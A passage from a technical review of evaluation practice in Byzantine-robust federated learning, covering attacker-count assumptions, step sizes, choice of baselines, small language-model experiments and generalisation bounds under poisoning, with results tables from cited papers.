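*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) finds that bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing work well when few workers are Byzantine, but perform significantly worse when there are more.

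New attacks also keep appearing. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a server that switches between several defences, then designed an attack that steers the model towards a nearby set of parameters with poor accuracy. The attack lowered test accuracy by 8 to 10 percent more than other leading attacks. They say existing defences should not be considered secure.

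### What the experimenter tells the server

Most experiments set f̂ to the correct number of attackers for the rules that need it. The SignGuard paper does this for the competing rules and calls the assumption somewhat unrealistic.

This makes those rules look better under attack than they would in practice, where f̂ may be too low or too high. A fairer test would fix f̂ in advance and vary f to cover both cases.

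The choice of step size can also favor the plain mean. A learning rate that works for the mean may be too large for a noisier rule, so using it for both can overstate A − C. Tuning each rule under the attack it will face avoids that problem but gives the server information it would not have before a real attack. Gaucher and colleagues tune their methods without Byzantine workers, which a real server could also do.

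Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, show how much the step size can matter. They study losses whose gradient can change faster where it is longer, so a step of ordinary size may overshoot. Their method divides the aggregated gradient by its length, so each step has exactly the length the server chose.

The MNIST images were sorted by digit and divided in order among 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. Every method used worker momentum and nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule, with the learning rate tuned for each combination. The next table gives accuracy when the Byzantine workers reversed their gradients.

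| Step-size method | Accuracy over the three aggregation rules |
|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 76.5–78.8% |
| Decaying learning rate | 81.8% |
| Decaying learning rate, normalised step | 86.0–86.1% |

With normalised steps, the choice of aggregation rule changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the server's method of setting step sizes changed it by several points. If an experiment tests two rules with different step sizes, any difference in accuracy may therefore come from the step sizes. Under false labels and under a delayed attack that reverses the honest average, the three step-size methods did about equally well, with accuracies between 88 and 96 percent.

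Normalisation does not remove the lasting error from unequal data. The guarantee for the length of the gradient still contains a term of 4κG, which does not shrink with more rounds. (Their κ uses plain distances instead of squared ones.)

Each average comes from three random seeds, and some results varied widely between seeds. One average for the constant learning rate was 76.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. Its standard error is 11.7/√3, or 6.8 points, which puts it only about 1.4 standard errors from 86.0 percent. The advantage over the decaying learning rate is much more certain, because both results varied by at most a few tenths of a point.

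The length of training can also distort the comparison. Shi and colleagues distinguish an error that persists from one that vanishes with more computation, which suggests continuing runs B and D to see whether the gap between them closes. If it does, the rule has slowed training; if it doesn't, the attack or the rule has moved the point at which training settles. Other settings also change the ranking of defences. *Blades* (2022), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, found that unequal data, noise added for privacy, and momentum all considerably affected robustness.

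### Choosing a reference

The same result can look good or bad depending on the baseline. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a compressed version of a trial-function method, which can tolerate a Byzantine majority. With unequal data (α = 0.2) and 70 percent of the workers Byzantine, inner-product manipulation attacks reduced its accuracy to 66.9 percent.

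| Reference | Accuracy | Shortfall of the 66.9% result |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, identically distributed data | 82.7% | 15.8 points |
| No attack, same unequal data | 84.2% | 17.3 points |
| No attack, identically distributed data | 91.0% | 24.1 points |

The paper uses the first reference, expresses the loss as 19 percent of the accuracy, and describes the method as highly robust to unequal data. That comparison fairly measures the effect of unequal data under this attack. The second comes closer to measuring the effect of the attack. Neither measures how much the protection reduces accuracy, which would require the plain mean at the same α.

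A reference model trained on all the data does not always perform best. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, using ten workers, two of them Byzantine. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The last column shows log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better.

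| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's data only | 66.8% | 0.772 |
| Plain mean under attack | 26.8% | 20.2 |
| Trimmed mean under attack | 75.1% | 0.628 |
| Median under attack | 75.1% | 0.636 |
| All data on one machine, no attack | 74.5% | 0.631 |

Both robust rules were slightly more accurate than the attack-free reference. The difference of 0.6 points is many times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but false gradients are unlikely to have improved accuracy. The robust methods solve a somewhat different optimisation problem, which uses one worker's loss and corrects it with all workers' gradients. That difference, or the strength of the penalty on nonzero coefficients, could explain the gap. By log loss, the median did slightly worse than the reference, so the ranking depends on the measure.

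The experiment shows that two attackers can ruin the plain mean, while both robust rules keep most of the benefit of the other workers' data. It cannot show that the robust rules lose no accuracy, because that would require a comparison with the same distributed method using the plain mean and no attackers. Wang and colleagues describe the result as evidence from one dataset and one attack construction.

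### Language models

Bolatov and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style model from scratch to predict the next character in about a million characters of Shakespeare. The model had four layers and about 400,000 parameters. They gave each of 20 workers a continuous stretch of the text, and three of the workers were Byzantine.

The experiments measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between. All methods reduced it from above 60 to between about 10 and 12, and normalised steps were the best or competitive in most cases. This shows that training can make progress under attack. The results table has no attack-free run, so it does not show how much lower the perplexity would have been without attackers or without a robust rule.

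*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tunes a far larger model, RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters and has already been trained on a large body of text. Its zero-order method estimates slopes from changes in the loss when the parameters move in random directions, without computing gradients. The table gives accuracy with identically distributed data.

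| Task | No attack | Hidden attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 92.9% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 84.9% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 95.6% | 95.5% | 88.5% |

Inner-product manipulation was the most damaging attack on all three tasks. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on sentiment and by 7 to 8 points on the other two, so testing on sentiment alone would have suggested much greater robustness. These differences are C − D, so they exclude any accuracy lost to the protection itself when there is no attack.

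Neither study closely resembles the training of a large language model, because the first study's model is tiny and the second's had already learned most of what it needed before any Byzantine worker took part. The zero-order results also provide little evidence about rules that compare full gradients that have hundreds of millions of coordinates, where small shifts in each coordinate can add up to a large bias.

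### Training error and generalisation error

A robust rule can lower test accuracy in two ways. Training may fail to reach a low loss on the honest workers' training data, or the model may fit those data well but do worse on new examples. In *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) call the first the optimisation error and the second the generalisation error, and point out that earlier work on robust training dealt mainly with the first.

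They study the second through stability. Imagine training twice, on datasets that differ in a single sample held by an honest worker. If the expected loss on any example changes by at most ε, the expected generalisation error is also at most ε. Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth, that gradients are no longer than C, and that each worker holds N samples. After T rounds with a small enough learning rate γ, an (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies

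ε ≤ 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)N) + √κ).

The first term is what remains without attackers, and it shrinks as the workers collect more data, but the second term does not. If the attackers can only falsify their training data, and the server averages the group of n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction, then f/(n − f) replaces √κ. Boudou and colleagues prove that this second limit is tight up to a constant. The table shows the two terms for this averaging rule with 15 workers.

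| Misbehaving workers | False data only, f/(n − f) | Any false gradient, √κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 15.0 |

The extra instability comes from selecting gradients. With the plain mean, changing one of the N samples on one of n workers moves the average by at most 2C/(nN). With a rule that keeps a subset, the same change can alter which subset is kept, replacing up to f gradients. For 15 workers, three of them misbehaving, with 1,000 samples each, the ordinary term is 1/12,000 and the selection term is 0.25.

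The test of the limit for arbitrary false gradients used a small constructed problem with 15 workers, one sample per worker and five rounds of training. An attack designed for this problem caused more instability than the best possible falsification of data, and the generalisation error was larger in the same proportion. The prediction fitted better with the κ measured during training than with its worst-case value. This is good evidence that the gap can exist, but it does not show how large the gap would be for a neural network trained on images.

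The result also qualifies the earlier finding by Farhadkhani and colleagues that false data and false gradients do comparable harm. That finding assumes that workers draw new samples each round, whereas Boudou and colleagues consider fixed datasets that workers reuse. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a worker computed its gradient from data it had committed to beforehand. Such proofs would limit attackers to falsifying data, though the server would still need a robust rule against false data.

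Experimenters can separate optimisation error from generalisation error by reporting the loss on the honest training data alongside test accuracy. If run D has a higher training loss than run B, the rule or the attack has interfered with optimisation. If the training losses match but D does worse on new examples, the problem is generalisation. The same comparison is useful for A and C, because a rule with f̂ above zero selects among gradients even when every worker is honest, and a single sample may change which ones it keeps.
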